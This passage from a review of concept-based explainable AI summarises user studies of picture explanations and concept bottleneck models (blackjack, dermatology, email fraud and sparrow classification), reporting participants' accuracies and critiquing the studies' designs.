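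Explanations can also show a concept through pictures instead of naming it. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The system explained each decision with small pictures of similar situations. Participants gave low ratings when the pictures got the most important feature wrong, which was a person's position relative to the tracks. They also gave lower ratings when the position was right but the actions varied, even though this variety could mean that the system had learned the general concept. They rated these sets about as low as sets that consistently showed the wrong action.

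This could be a problem for attributes. The best evidence that a unit detects stripes would be a mixture of images of zebras, shirts and fish, and people might mistake that variety for imprecision. Müller's study was small and concerned actions, so this still needs testing on attributes.

### Do concepts help people decide?

Predicting a network's output is an artificial task. Concept bottleneck models are supposed to help people make better decisions, and two newer studies tested whether they do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from an image. Showing the concepts as well as the advice raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting people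 correct the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had only 13 people.

Furby and colleagues also gave 12 dermatology experts a model that correctly diagnosed 70% of the study's skin images. The experts' accuracy was 78.3%, but all of them could see and change the concepts, so there was no comparison group. Their corrections generally made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between the concepts people consider important and those the model relies on.

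Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger experiments, with 705 people in the final samples. One group of participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and another sorted photographs of two similar species of sparrow. The models used six concepts each and were right about 80% of the items. These are the participants' accuracies:

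| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For the sparrows, both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, while the predicted class alone was not. But neither version with concepts differed significantly from the predicted class alone, so the table doesn't show that the concepts added anything.

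The evidence that concepts help comes from the participants who changed them. About a third of those who could change the sparrows' concepts never did. When these people were excluded, accuracy in that group was 86%, just significantly higher than with the predicted class alone (p = 0.049). But the exclusion may have left a more careful group of people. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This is only partly reassuring, because correcting the concepts didn't improve accuracy for emails anyway. Participants did make sensible corrections to the sparrows' concepts, changing 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

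The concepts helped people less when the model was wrong. When it named the wrong sparrow, participants who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time, or 65% excluding those who never made a change. The published averages imply that people with no help identified roughly 69% of these birds correctly, though the difference was not significant.

Bogani and colleagues also avoided wrong labels by choosing only photographs in which all six attributes were clearly visible and checking the labels by hand. Someone using an ordinary CUB bottleneck model would have 112 attributes to inspect, with labels that nobody had checked this way.
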